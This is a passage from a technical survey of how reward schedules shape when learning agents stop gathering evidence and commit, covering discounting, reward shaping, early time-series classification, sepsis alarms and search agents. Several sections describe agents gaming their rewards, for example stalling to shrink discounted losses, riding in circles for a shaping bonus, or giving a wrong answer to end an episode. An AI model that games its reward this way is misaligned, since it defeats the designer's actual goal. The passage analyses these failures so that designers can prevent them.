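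Once the agent has missed a one-time bonus, the reward schedule gives it no further reason to hurry. If further tests are free, it can keep testing until it is almost certain. This option also makes waiting more attractive in the first place, so the bonus for a correct guess would have to exceed 0.429 to make guessing early the better choice. A designer who wants the agent to have a reason to hurry after the first step also needs a charge or a discount.

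A deadline has the opposite pattern. The agent loses nothing by using all the available time, but then it has to answer with whatever confidence it has. If each test also carries a small charge, the confidence required to stop testing falls as time runs out. Suppose the charge is 0.02 per test, and a first result for commas has raised the agent's confidence to 0.955. With two tests left, the agent should continue, because being able to run both is worth 0.027 and the expected charge is only 0.023. With one test left, it should stop, because one more result cannot change its answer. An evaluator who required the same confidence at every step would misjudge one of these decisions.

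If the agent doesn't know when the deadline will fall, the pressure to act begins earlier. A deadline that has the same chance of arriving at every step works like a constant discount factor. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any of the next ten steps, the chance that it comes next starts at 10%, reaches 20% after five steps without it, and is 100% before the last step, so the agent should become less patient as it waits.

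A prize for being first also works like a discount. Suppose a rival has a 25% chance of answering while the agent tests. If any answer from the rival ends the contest, the prize has the same effect as a γ of 0.75, and testing first (0.675) is worth less than guessing (0.70). If the prize instead goes to the first correct answer, and the rival is right 80% of the time with errors independent of the agent's, the rival takes the prize only 20% of the time. Testing first is then worth 0.72, so the agent should test.

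The designer doesn't fully control how strongly a prize rewards acting early, because that depends on how fast the rivals are. Suppose two identical agents compete to give the first correct answer. Each may answer once, and they split the prize if both are right at the same time. If both test, with independent errors, each expects 0.495 of the prize. If one guesses while the other tests, the guesser expects 0.70 and the tester 0.27. If both guess, each expects 0.35. Guessing is better whatever the rival does, so both guess. The chance that at least one of them is right falls from 99% to 70%, although neither agent has misjudged anything.

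### When the expected reward is negative

A discount factor also shrinks losses, so an agent that expects a loss and cannot abstain does better by stalling. In the comma example with a penalty of 3, ten idle steps at γ = 0.9 reduce the expected loss from 0.2 to about 0.07. If the episode has a step limit and running out of time incurs no penalty, the agent does best by idling until the limit. The designer has then unintentionally let the agent abstain without penalty, but only after the longest possible delay.

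Tannira and Bettencourt derive a rule for losses under which the agent should wait until the loss's growth rate overtakes the discount rate. If the growth rate rises by 1 percentage point per step and the discount rate is 5%, the agent should act at step 5.

They also explain why people often prefer to get a loss over with. Waiting can bring dread, which they model as a penalty that builds up at a rate proportional to the loss. If that rate is above the discount rate, taking the loss at once is best. A designer can get the same effect with a penalty for each step. The penalty must exceed (1 − γ) times the expected loss to remove the incentive to stall. This threshold is 0.02 in the example and 0.10 when the agent is at even odds and expects to lose 1.

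Leaving penalties undiscounted also stops delay from improving a negative expected reward. At γ = 0.9, an idle step then lowers the expected reward from −0.20 to −0.27, because it shrinks only the possible gain. Subtracting a fixed amount per step, without discounting, also avoids the problem, since each extra step lowers the total whether the agent expects a gain or a loss. But if the search is long and the penalty for a wrong answer is small, the agent may give a wrong answer just to end the episode.

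### Which time bonuses leave the best policy unchanged

Designers sometimes add rewards to help an agent learn, without meaning to change which behaviour is best. This is called reward shaping, and it can change the best behaviour by accident. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes a bicycle that loses 1 for each step and earns 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal, a step forward and a step back together earn 1, so the bicycle can earn more by going in circles than by arriving. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal and did not penalize it for driving away. It drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

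Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the form of added reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). With no discounting (γ = 1), moving to a state whose potential is 3 higher earns an extra 3, and moving back loses 3, so the agent gains no extra reward by going in circles.

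Over a whole episode, the intermediate potentials cancel. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, write the total for an episode of T steps as

shaped total = original total + γ^T Φ(last state) − Φ(first state).

The agent does not choose the first state, so that state's potential shifts every policy's total reward by the same amount. But the agent's choices affect where and when the episode ends, so the last state's potential can shift the totals of different policies by different amounts. If every final state has a potential of zero, the best policy stays the same.

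*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows that shaping can change which goal is best if the potential is not zero at the end of an episode. In its example, an agent can choose between a goal worth 100, with potential 10, and a goal worth 0, with potential 1,000. Keeping those potentials at the end makes the goal worth 0 the better choice. Shaping normally takes back each added potential on the next step, but the last state has no next step (*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2025).

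The formula gives a simple test for time bonuses. A bonus passes if the total extra reward over a complete episode doesn't depend on when the agent stopped or what it did. A bonus for committing early fails. A penalty per step also fails when episodes vary in length, unless the schedule cancels all the penalties at the end, in which case they give the agent no incentive to finish.

Even when the potential changes with time, any extra reward for acting early that remains in the total changes the objective. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) sets out the time-dependent version, in which each step adds γ times the new potential of the state reached and subtracts the old potential of the state left. The intermediate potentials cancel in the discounted total, so to preserve the objective, the final potential must still be zero or otherwise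 independent of the agent's actions. The designer therefore has to justify any extra reward that remains by a real loss from delay.

A bonus that fails the test may still be harmless. In the comma example, a bonus of 0.10 for an early correct answer raises the value of guessing to 0.77, but the agent should still test. Ng and colleagues proved that any addition not of the potential form can change the best policy in some task. Jenner and colleagues found that this remains true even when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible, provided that the agent's actions could still determine which of the remaining moves happens. A designer who uses a bonus without a potential therefore has to check its effect in the task at hand.

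Shaping can safely encourage an agent to gather evidence. In the comma example with no discounting, the potential can be the agent's confidence in its best answer, dropping to zero when the agent commits. If a test points to commas, the agent immediately earns 0.255, because its confidence rises from 0.7 to 0.955. Committing then subtracts 0.955 and adds 1 if the answer is right. Every episode's total is the original reward minus 0.7, so the test is still worth 0.20, but the agent gets feedback as soon as it runs the test.

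If the designer rewarded gains in confidence and never subtracted the potential afterward, the test would be worth 0.40 to the agent. The agent would then run it even with a penalty of 0.30, although the true value of the information is only 0.20. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) makes a similar distinction between one-time and repeated bonuses. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone cannot accumulate, although it may still change which course of action scores best. A bonus repeated at every step is riskier because it can reward the agent for prolonging the episode.

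### When evidence improves while options expire

In the comma example, the agent could give either answer before or after the test. But real delays often remove some options and leave others open, so a single bonus for all early action is a crude incentive. Liu and colleagues study this situation using Maturing Markov Decision Processes. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical model of a task with states, actions and rewards. In the maturing version, the task has stages, and each new stage brings better information but permanently closes some options. Actions that close at the end of the current stage are called "expiring", and those that remain available are called "persistent".

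Their main theorem compares three ways of using the persistent actions. The agent can take the best one now, choose one now but carry it out in the next stage, or wait for the new information and then choose. The information gain, δ, is the value of choosing after the information arrives minus the value of choosing before it, with the action delayed in both cases. The delay loss, c, is an upper limit on how much any persistent action loses by happening one stage later. If c is no greater than δ, the agent can ignore all persistent actions for now and still make an optimal decision by considering only the expiring actions and the option of moving to the next stage.

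The same comparison reproduces the threshold in the comma example. The three plans are worth 0.7, 0.7γ and 0.9γ, so the information gain δ is 0.2γ and the delay loss c is 0.7(1 − γ). c is no greater than δ when γ is at least 0.778. If c is larger than δ, the theorem doesn't imply that the agent should commit, but it limits the harm from waiting to c − δ. At γ = 0.75, that limit is 0.025, which equals the difference between the value of guessing (0.7) and the value of testing first (0.675).

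A second theorem covers the case where the loss from delay may be too large. The agent should then also consider any persistent action that is worth more now than the best expiring action. Finding those actions exactly would require solving the task, so Liu and colleagues use bounds. They discard an early persistent action when even an optimistic estimate of its value is no better than the value of a workable plan that starts with an expiring action. They also warn that waiting can use up resources or close later opportunities, and that c has to include those losses even when the task has no explicit penalty for delay.

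Their main experiments concern a shop that orders stock for 13 weeks. On Monday it can order from a regular supplier at 1.0 per unit or a flexible supplier at 1.5. By Thursday the regular supplier has closed, but the shop has a better forecast, which identifies the coming week's level of demand 80% of the time instead of 58%. Orders from both days arrive the following Monday. Without a late fee, the shop loses nothing by postponing a flexible order.

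Liu and colleagues trained one group of agents that could place any order on Monday and another that had to leave flexible orders until Thursday. The restricted agents earned 2,514.0 on average and the unrestricted ones 2,381.5. The best policy was available to both groups, so the restriction must have helped by making a good policy easier to learn. When the shop reviewed its orders daily, the average gap on validation episodes fell from 10,539.0 after 50,000 training steps to 311.7 after 250,000. Much of the advantage therefore came from faster learning, although one very bad unrestricted run inflated the average gap partway through training.

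The better forecast raised earnings by 354.5 for restricted agents and 286.1 for unrestricted ones. The researchers chose the forecast accuracy after trying several levels on the same evaluation data, and the extra benefit to restricted agents was not clear at the other levels.

They then added a surcharge for each flexible unit ordered on Thursday and reduced the regular supplier's capacity. The surcharge is an early-commitment premium, since the same order earns more if the agent places it on Monday. For 12 possible situations in the final ordering week, they calculated exactly how much an agent that plays perfectly would lose if early flexible orders were banned. The next table compares those losses with the ban's effects on trained agents in the same 12 situations and over full 13-week episodes.

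| Surcharge per unit | Effect of the ban under perfect play, final week | Effect on trained agents, final week | Effect on trained agents, full episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | +2.7 | +43.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | +2.0 | +179.0 |
| 1 | −2.6 | +0.2 | +209.9 |
| 1.5 | −6.4 | −2.4 | +154.8 |
| 2 | −10.8 | −7.6 | +52.0 |
| 2.5 | −16.6 | −14.2 | −19.9 |
| 3 | −22.6 | −20.6 | −91.2 |

Under perfect play, early flexible orders first become worthwhile at a surcharge of about 0.539, when the shop has no stock and expects medium or high demand. Below that surcharge, the better forecast is worth at least as much as the money saved by ordering early. At a surcharge of 1, early flexible orders are necessary in half of the 12 situations. For example, when the shop has 60 units in stock and expects high demand, ordering 16.8 flexible units early, along with 60 regular ones, is worth 219.70. No plan without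 an early flexible order is worth more than 214.60 in that situation.

Yet at that surcharge the ban raised full-episode earnings by 209.9, its largest benefit. The agents that had to wait paid 146.4 more in surcharges but earned 356.3 more before surcharges. The full-episode figure covers many more orders than the exact calculation, so the two aren't directly comparable. The final-week agents are a fairer comparison, and the ban raised their earnings by only 0.2 at a surcharge of 1. Unrestricted agents in that experiment earned 188.3 out of a possible 202.8. Learning errors lost them far more than the 2.6 in possible earnings that the ban ruled out, so simplifying their choice could still help.

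The more selective method kept the early orders that might be worthwhile. It removed 79% of the candidate early flexible orders when there was no surcharge and 59% when the surcharge was 3, and it always left at least one optimal choice. In the final-week experiment, agents trained with it earned slightly more on average than unrestricted agents at every surcharge. They earned less than agents under the complete ban at surcharges of 0 and 0.5, but 1.3 more at a surcharge of 1 and 22.3 more at 3. A complete ban on early commitment therefore works best when waiting costs little or nothing, and a designer should loosen it as the true delay cost rises.

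Other experiments support the idea that the restriction mainly helps imperfect decision-makers. In a simulated cash-management task with five accounts, limiting early transfers to the routes about to close improved a trained agent's score from −552.0 to −434.3. An agent that chose at random gained 69.5. A planning program, which had the best score, chose the same transfers with and without the restriction. The trained agent's gain fell from 117.7 to 53.9 when the researchers aligned how the restricted and unrestricted versions encoded actions, so part of it came from differences in encoding.

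In a maze task, some agents made the opposite error to premature commitment. Agents looked for treasure while clues narrowed down its location and rockfalls closed rooms. In the larger maze, unrestricted agents often moved on to the next clue too soon. They ended the first stage early in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.8% for restricted agents, and collected fewer chests while the rewards were higher. Rewarding patience more would have made the problem worse, because these agents needed to use the expiring options before waiting for better information.

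A designer can often use the same idea without changing the reward. If a coding agent can delete a file just as easily after checking what depends on it, the designer can block deletion until the agent has checked. This loses almost nothing when the check is quick. Penalizing every early action more heavily would also discourage harmless ones, such as opening the file.

### When higher early pay increases exploration

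Contract theory gives a case where paying more for early success encourages exploration, although the examples so far suggest the opposite effect. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models an investor who pays an entrepreneur to solve a problem. The entrepreneur can keep working on existing approaches or pay a private cost to open a new one, which may or may not be capable of solving the problem. The investor cannot see how widely the entrepreneur searches and can only promise a share of the value of success. That share may depend on when success comes.

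With a constant share, the entrepreneur bears the whole cost of opening a new approach but receives only part of the benefit, and so opens too few. A share that falls over time can partly correct this. A new approach raises the chance of success now and in every later period, so the investor gains most when the entrepreneur opens it early. A high share later would also weaken the incentive to succeed now, because the entrepreneur would lose less by failing.

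Suppose an entrepreneur has two rounds in which to succeed, and the existing approach has a 20% chance in each. Opening another approach costs the entrepreneur 0.25 and raises the chance to 50% in each round. Success in either round is worth 1 and ends the work. If the investor pays 0.60 for success in either round, opening the new approach raises the entrepreneur's expected pay by 0.234, which is less than the cost. Raising the pay to 0.65 in both rounds makes the new approach worthwhile, and the investor then expects to pay 0.488. Paying 0.82 for success in the first round and 0.10 in the second also makes it worthwhile, but lowers the investor's expected payment to 0.435. Late pay is a weak incentive here because an entrepreneur who explored has often already succeeded by the second round.

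In Wu's full model, the incentive to explore depends on the current share plus the rate at which it is falling, divided by the entrepreneur's discount rate. With a discount rate of 1, a share of 0.7 that is falling at 0.1 per unit of time gives the same incentive as a constant share of 0.8. Wu finds that when the investor and the entrepreneur both know how hard the problem is, the best contract of the kind he analyses pays a share that keeps falling. In his numerical example, this contract produces more exploration early and less later than one in which the investor sets a new share at each moment without promising future ones.

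Uncertainty about difficulty can instead favor a reward that rises over time. As time passes without success, both sides become more pessimistic, and the investor may need to offer more to keep the entrepreneur searching. Wu isolates this effect in a simpler problem with one approach that everyone knows can work, where the best share never falls while the entrepreneur is working. In the full model, the two effects can combine to make the share fall, rise and then fall again. A designer whose tasks vary widely in difficulty therefore cannot assume that a steadily falling reward is best, even for encouraging exploration.

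Wu's results cover only contracts under which the entrepreneur always divides effort between new and existing approaches. They leave out deadlines, which Wu considers plausible but difficult to analyse. A more important limitation for agents that answer questions is that a failed attempt in the model earns nothing and the work continues, so the entrepreneur cannot collect early pay by guessing. The closest match in AI is a task with unlimited attempts, such as writing a program that must pass a complete set of tests. In the comma example, the agent can answer only once and a guess has a 70% chance of earning the early bonus, so the same schedule rewards it for skipping the test.

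An AI agent in training also loses nothing by exploring unless the reward includes a penalty for it, such as a deduction for each search. If that penalty makes the agent explore too little, the designer can often reduce it directly. A larger reward for early success becomes more useful when the penalty reflects a real expense and the designer cannot tell a new approach from more work on an old one.

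## Training classifiers that decide before all the data are in

Early classification of time series requires the designer to specify a penalty for delay. Readings arrive one after another, for example from a heart monitor or a factory sensor. At each step a program either waits for the next reading or names a class, such as "faulty" or "sound", which ends the episode. It can't choose which readings to collect. It receives one penalty if it names the wrong class and another that grows with the share of the series it has seen. Wald's sequential test doesn't apply directly because successive readings depend on one another.

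Most systems have two components. A classifier outputs a probability for each class at every step, and a trigger, or stopping rule, determines when to release the answer.

### Following one series through the reward

Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2025), in *Alert*, used RL to train a trigger, also called Alert. Let C_d(t) be the delay cost of answering at step t, and C_m the misclassification cost, which is zero for a correct answer. The rewards are

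waiting at step t: C_d(t − 1) − C_d(t)

answering at step t: C_d(t − 1) − C_d(t) − C_m

The delay terms add up over the episode, so the total reward is minus the delay cost when the system answers, minus the cost of any error. Renault and Cornuéjols (2026), in *End-to-end Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Environments*, use the same reward for DQeND, a system that jointly learns what to answer and when.

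A weight α balances the two penalties. In the simplest version, the penalty is α for an error and 1 − α for seeing the whole series, with the latter spread evenly over the series' length. With α = 0.8, the value in the DQeND experiments, the penalty is 0.8 for an error and 0.01 for each 5% of the series seen.

Suppose a program receives a pump's vibration signal in 20 equal parts, with a penalty of 0.01 for each part it uses and 0.8 for a wrong answer. After five parts, the classifier puts the probability of "faulty" at 70%. Answering now has an expected total of −0.05 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.29. If three more parts would raise the chance of being right to 90%, waiting for them has an expected total of −0.08 − 0.1 × 0.8 = −0.16, so the program should wait. Its total will then be −0.08 if it answers correctly and −0.88 if it doesn't. With these penalties, one more part is worth waiting for if it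 raises the chance of being right by more than 1.25 percentage points.

Renault and colleagues also tried applying the whole delay penalty at the end of the episode, and found no clear difference. Another version ignored errors and scored the trigger only on how close it came to the time that would have had the lowest total penalty in hindsight. It did badly at every penalty setting. The best time in hindsight is a poor target because a lucky guess on the first reading makes the first step look best.

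The main experiments used a discount factor of 1. Lowering it tended to make the trigger's predictions come later, which worsened results where the penalty for delay was high. This is the stalling problem from the previous section, which arises here because every reward is zero or negative.

### Thresholds, forecasts and learned triggers

The simplest trigger makes the classifier answer as soon as its highest probability passes a fixed threshold. The designer picks the threshold that gives the lowest average cost on training data. The decision to answer then depends only on current confidence, not on how much time has passed or what later readings might add.

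Economy, a family of methods described in *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (2020), forecasts the cost of answering at every later step. Its best version sorts series into bands by the classifier's current confidence and learns from complete training series how they move between bands. For example, a series in the second of five bands might have a 30% chance of staying there at the next step and a 55% chance of moving higher. Economy repeats this calculation for each remaining step, adds the delay cost, and answers when it forecasts no lower cost at a later step. Calimera has the same goal, but it trains models to directly predict the difference between the cost of answering now and the lowest cost of answering later.

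Economy's advantage depended on looking several steps ahead. On 45 real datasets, it had lower costs than an earlier rule that combined confidence with elapsed time, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when Economy could look only one step ahead. Looking only one step ahead was also the mistake in the comma example.

Alert learns its rule from examples of waiting and answering. Its strongest version, Alert+, uses the predicted class, the classifier's confidence in it, its lead over the second-best class and the time. Whether Alert waits or answers doesn't change the readings, so the researchers could calculate the reward for both actions at every step of every training series. Alert therefore avoids the problem that held back the language models in the key-and-hammer puzzles, where RL never tried the right action.

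Whether these triggers beat a plain confidence threshold depends heavily on the costs. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, compared nine published triggers and simple baselines on 77 datasets, using the same classifier throughout. With equal costs for all errors and a steady delay cost, the threshold was among the best four methods, alongside Economy and Calimera. When they made a missed anomaly 100 times as costly as a false alarm and let the delay cost grow exponentially, the threshold was no longer in the top group. It still did fairly well because the delay cost rose sharply only after about 60% of the series, and the classifier was usually confident enough to decide by then.

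Alert+ was tested under similar lopsided costs on 30 datasets. At α = 0.8, the first 5% of the series adds about 0.05 to the delay cost and the last 5% adds 4.1, so the level of confidence worth waiting for changes greatly over the series. Alert+ had significantly lower costs than the threshold from α = 0.4 upwards, and than all five other methods at 0.8. It usually decided later than they did, but the reduction in error costs was larger than the added delay cost. With steady delay costs and equal error costs, Renault and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods.

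Much of Alert+'s gain seems to come from its inputs. An RL trigger limited to the same information as Economy did worse than Economy on almost 85% of datasets at α = 0.8. Giving Calimera all of Alert+'s inputs narrowed the gap but didn't close it, and removing the time from Alert+ hurt performance more than removing any other input. These results give a designer with a steady delay cost little reason to start with RL, and Alert+ also took a median of 123 seconds to train, compared with 0.05 seconds for the threshold.

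### What happens as delay gets more expensive

Tai, Wu and Tseng (2026), in *FETERS*, give a clear picture of the trade-off. Their method doesn't use RL and picks one stopping point for each dataset. If r is the share of the series seen, it chooses the r that maximizes accuracy × (1 − 0.95r^p). A smaller p makes early delay more expensive. At r = 0.25, for instance, the multiplier is 0.94 with p = 2 and 0.59 with p = 0.6. These are the averages over 69 datasets with full training data:

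| Delay penalty | Share of series seen | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4% | 84.3% |
| p = 2.0 | 25.4% | 74.9% |
| p = 1.5 | 21.7% | 73.8% |
| p = 1.0 | 18.0% | 70.9% |
| p = 0.6 | 15.1% | 68.8% |

The first penalty reduces the share of the series used by 45 percentage points and lowers accuracy by 9.4 points. Going from p = 2.0 to p = 0.6 saves only another 10 points of the series but lowers accuracy by a further 6.1, almost three times as much accuracy lost per point saved. Good results with a mild penalty therefore don't imply that a stronger one will offer as good a trade-off.

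An older RL system in the same comparison, EARLIEST, answered after 6.3% of the series on average and was right only 34.1% of the time. The FETERS classifier was right 54.0% of the time when it answered every series at a fixed 5%, so answering early can't alone explain EARLIEST's low accuracy. Tai and colleagues ran EARLIEST with its recommended settings and didn't retune its balance between speed and accuracy for each dataset, so the cause may be both an untuned speed weight and a weak classifier.

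Other systems seem less sensitive to the choice of rewards and penalties. *Learning Dynamic Neural Evidence Representations for Time-Adaptive Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) trains a trigger to decide when there is enough brain signal to act. The rate at which the system conveyed information stayed stable when the researchers varied the penalty for extending the recording, the reward for a correct stop and the penalty for a wrong one. But that rate combines speed and accuracy, so it can stay stable while one improves and the other worsens. Each plotted result also averages over one of the three settings, which could hide a combination that performs badly.

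Average decision time can also mislead. *When Evidence is Sparse* points out that alarm systems usually measure earliness only over the cases in which they raise an alarm. A program can then look faster by not raising alarms in difficult cases, so an evaluator also needs to know the share of real failures it caught.

### When costs or data change after training

A trigger trained under one set of costs may act too early or too late when those costs change. In *Early Classification of Time Series in Non-Stationary Cost Regimes*, Renault, Cornuéjols and colleagues (2026) varied α from 1 down to 0.1 and back while triggers kept learning on artificial data. As α fell and delay was penalised more heavily, most triggers acted earlier and made more errors, then returned to their old behaviour when α rose again. A threshold that weighted all past results equally adapted poorly, while one that gradually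 discounted old results did much better. Economy needed no retraining because it takes the current costs as an input. It did less well when costs varied randomly from case to case, and Alert and a version of Calimera outperformed it there.

Changes in the data are harder to handle, because the right answer and the right moment to give it can both shift. Renault and Cornuéjols tested this by hiding digit-like shapes in artificial series and altering them in four ways. The table shows the average cost per series at α = 0.8; lower costs are better. ELECTS also learns the answer and the timing together, but without reinforcement learning.

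| Change after training | DQeND | Alert, classifier and trigger updated | Alert, trigger frozen | ELECTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape moves gradually later | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Noise gradually increases | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Shape jumps from start to end | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Class definitions change repeatedly | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

When the shape came later in the series, DQeND learned to wait longer. When noise hid the shape, it learned to answer almost immediately, which was also right. With two equally likely classes and no usable evidence, the expected loss is about 0.40 for an immediate guess and 0.60 for a guess at the end of the series.

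Repeated changes in the class definitions exposed a weakness in DQeND, which answered earlier and earlier as the experiment went on, while the timing of ELECTS stayed fairly stable. Renault and Cornuéjols suspect this happened because policy updates accumulated across the changes. They also note that DQeND receives each series only up to the moment it answers, whereas ELECTS learns from the whole series.

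That limit could make early answering hard to unlearn. DQeND takes a random action 5% of the time, and only one of its three actions is to wait. If its policy is to answer at every step, it has a 1 in 216,000 chance of seeing three further readings, so it would get almost no evidence that waiting had become worthwhile. A designer can guard against this by letting some series run to the end regardless of the agent's answer, provided that the answer doesn't change what happens next.

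### Scoring early alarms for sepsis

The 2019 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge (Reyna et al., 2020) rewarded early alarms for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Programs received hourly records from intensive care patients and decided each hour whether to raise an alarm. An alarm earned points only from 12 hours before the onset of sepsis to 3 hours after it, with the highest reward at 6 hours before. There was no penalty for not raising an alarm until that peak, after which the penalty grew over time.

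| Time relative to onset | Alarm | Silence | Break-even confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 hours before | −0.05 | 0 | never worthwhile |
| 9 hours before | 0.50 | 0 | 9.1% |
| 6 hours before | 1.00 | 0 | 4.8% |
| At onset | 0.33 | −1.33 | 2.9% |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2.00 | 2.4% |

A false alarm for a patient without sepsis lowered the score by 0.05 per hour. The last column is calculated on the assumption that the patient is either at that point or will never develop sepsis. Under this schedule, a program should raise the alarm even when its estimated probability of sepsis is low.

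The scores also add up over time. Alarming throughout the rewarded window earns 7.5 points, while staying silent loses 10, and the difference equals the penalty for 350 hours of false alarms. Starting 6 hours before onset instead of 12 forgoes 2.5 points, which equals the penalty for 50 hours of alarms outside the window. A program that can predict that a patient is likely to develop sepsis, but not when, therefore scores best by starting its alarms early and continuing them. Whether that is premature depends on how much harm a false alarm does on a ward. The score doesn't account for nurses beginning to ignore the alarms. However, each hourly alarm is only a partial commitment, because the program can withdraw it an hour later.

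The organizers scaled the results so that a program that never raised an alarm would score 0 and a perfect program would score 1. The winning entry scored 0.360 overall but below 0 at a third hospital, whose records the teams had not seen.

Later work questioned which event such alarms should precede. The challenge dated onset partly by when clinicians ordered blood cultures and antibiotics, so a program could earn points for an alarm raised after a doctor already suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in a widely used commercial sepsis model. When they counted predictions made up to the point when patients met the criteria for sepsis, the model ranked a patient who developed sepsis above one who didn't 62% of the time. The figure fell to 47%, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only predictions made before clinicians had recognized the illness. A schedule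 should measure earliness from the moment people would have acted anyway, since an alarm after that saves no time.

Early alarms can still be useful. Adams and colleagues (2022) studied another system in several hospitals and found that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alarm a clinician confirmed within three hours. Prompt confirmation wasn't randomized, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the gap.

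### How people respond when the prize falls

Clark and colleagues (2006) compared a fixed prize with a falling one in the Information Sampling Task. A person sees 25 closed boxes, each hiding one of two colours, and opens as many as they like before saying which colour is more common. In one condition, a correct answer earns 100 points however many boxes they open. In the other, the prize starts at 250 points and falls by 10 with every box opened. A wrong answer loses 100 points in both. The researchers lengthened the pause after quick answers so that guessing wouldn't end the session sooner.

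With the fixed prize, a person who cares only about points should keep opening boxes until 13 show the same colour. With the falling prize, if each box is equally likely to hide either colour, someone who decides in advance how many boxes to open does best with three. The expected score is then 99, compared with 75 for guessing without opening any.

People opened fewer boxes when the prize fell. Even when the prize was fixed, they tended to stop before they were certain. This suggests that effort or boredom, which the points don't include, also discouraged them from opening boxes. Current and former users of amphetamines or opiates gathered less evidence than the comparison group, and this result helped make the task a common measure of impulsive decisions.

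Bennett and colleagues (2017) found a fault in the usual calculation of how likely people were to be right when they stopped opening boxes. It treats each unopened box as a coin toss, whatever the open boxes show. After three blue boxes and no others, it gives blue a 74% chance of being the majority. If every mix of colours was equally likely at the start, the correct figure is 95%. The calculation makes people look more reckless than they are. The number of boxes opened doesn't depend on this calculation, so the effect of the falling prize still holds.

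People may gather enough evidence, or even too much, when doing so reduces their prize. Juni, Gureckis and Maloney (2016) had people look for a hidden target on a screen, where each extra clue made the target easier to hit but the prize smaller. They calculated the best number of clues for two price schedules. People bought too many under one and about the right number under the other.

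## Training search agents that choose when to answer

The classifiers in the previous section could get more evidence only by waiting for the next reading. A search agent picks its own evidence. It writes a query, reads the results, and then searches again or answers. This makes timing harder to learn. A training program can replay a recorded heart trace and calculate the reward for stopping at each point, but a search agent has to run a query to find out what it returns.

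### A puzzle with a known best policy

Ding and colleagues start with a version of the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman analysed in 1979. One of several boxes holds a prize worth 1, and each box has a known probability of holding it. The agent can commit to a box without looking inside, or check a box first, which multiplies its eventual reward by γ. A programmer looking for a bug faces the same choice between changing the suspicious code at once and first writing a test to see whether that code is at fault.

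The paper's rule is to commit if the most likely box has a probability above γ, and otherwise to check that box. The rule is exact with two boxes, because one check always reveals where the prize is. Checking is therefore worth γ, while committing is worth the higher of the two probabilities.

With three or more boxes, an empty box can leave the question open, so checking is worth less than γ. An agent should still commit when its best probability is above γ, but committing can also be better when that probability is below γ. Suppose the probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and γ is 0.6. Committing is worth 0.50. If the agent checks the most likely box and finds it empty, two equally likely boxes remain, and the best it can do from there is worth 0.6. Checking first is therefore worth 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48, but an agent following the short rule would still check. The loss grows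 when the remaining probability is spread over many boxes. With one box at 0.5 and ten at 0.05, committing is still worth 0.50, but checking first is worth only 0.34.

The paper's appendix gives the exact method, which works backwards from the last remaining box. If q is the probability of the likeliest box, and V′ is the value of the puzzle that remains when that box turns out to be empty, then

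value now = the larger of q and γ(q + (1 − q)V′).

When only one box remains, its value is 1. Rearranging the formula shows that the agent should commit when q is at least γV′/(1 − γ + γV′). This threshold equals γ only when V′ is 1, as it is with two boxes. In the three-box example, the threshold is 0.474.

The same example shows how the short rule differs from looking one step ahead. Finding the prize ends the search, so a plan only needs to specify how many empty boxes the agent will check before it guesses.

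| Checks before guessing | Expected reward | At γ = 0.60 | At γ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75γ | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.5γ + 0.5γ² | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The agent should start checking once γ passes 0.618. Under the short rule it starts at 0.5, so it checks too much. If it looks only one check ahead, it starts at 0.667 and checks too little.

Ding and colleagues gave 100 three-box puzzles to Qwen3-8B, a small language model that can write out its reasoning before it acts. The exact policy earned 0.649 on average. The table shows how often the model's moves matched that policy and how much the model earned.

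| | Probabilities withheld | Probabilities supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 11% match, reward 0.441 | 20% match, reward 0.436 |
| Reasoning on | 23% match, reward 0.476 | 94% match, reward 0.625 |

No agent could reliably match the exact policy without the probabilities, so the low scores in the first column are weak evidence about the model's judgement. The second column is more informative because the model had all the information it needed and still failed unless it could reason. In one puzzle, the probabilities were 0.04, 0.68 and 0.28, and γ was 0.2. With reasoning off, the model checked the 0.04 box, then the 0.68 box, and then guessed the third, when the reward for a correct guess was only 0.04. With reasoning on, it calculated an expected reward of 0.68 for guessing immediately and 0.192 for checking first, so it guessed.

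### Giving the agent its own odds

Real tasks rarely come with stated probabilities, so Calibrate-Then-Act, a method from Ding and colleagues, estimates them separately and puts them in the agent's prompt. The agent then has to weigh these probabilities against the discount, as it did with the boxes.

The first experiment used PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts. The agent could answer from memory or look up one document first. Looking up the document multiplied its reward by a factor γ, which varied by question from 0.1 to 0.65. The agent should look up the document when γ times its chance of being right afterwards is at least its chance of being right from memory.

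The model greatly overestimated that second probability, with the calibration error of 0.618 mentioned earlier. To correct this, the researchers compared its stated confidence with its actual success rate on a separate set of questions. They then used isotonic regression to fit a curve that converts confidence into success rate and never slopes downwards. This reduced the calibration error to 0.029.

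An agent can have a low calibration error and still be bad at choosing when to answer. An estimate of 23% for every question would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't help the agent decide which questions to look up. The test of the estimates is whether using them raises the agent's reward.

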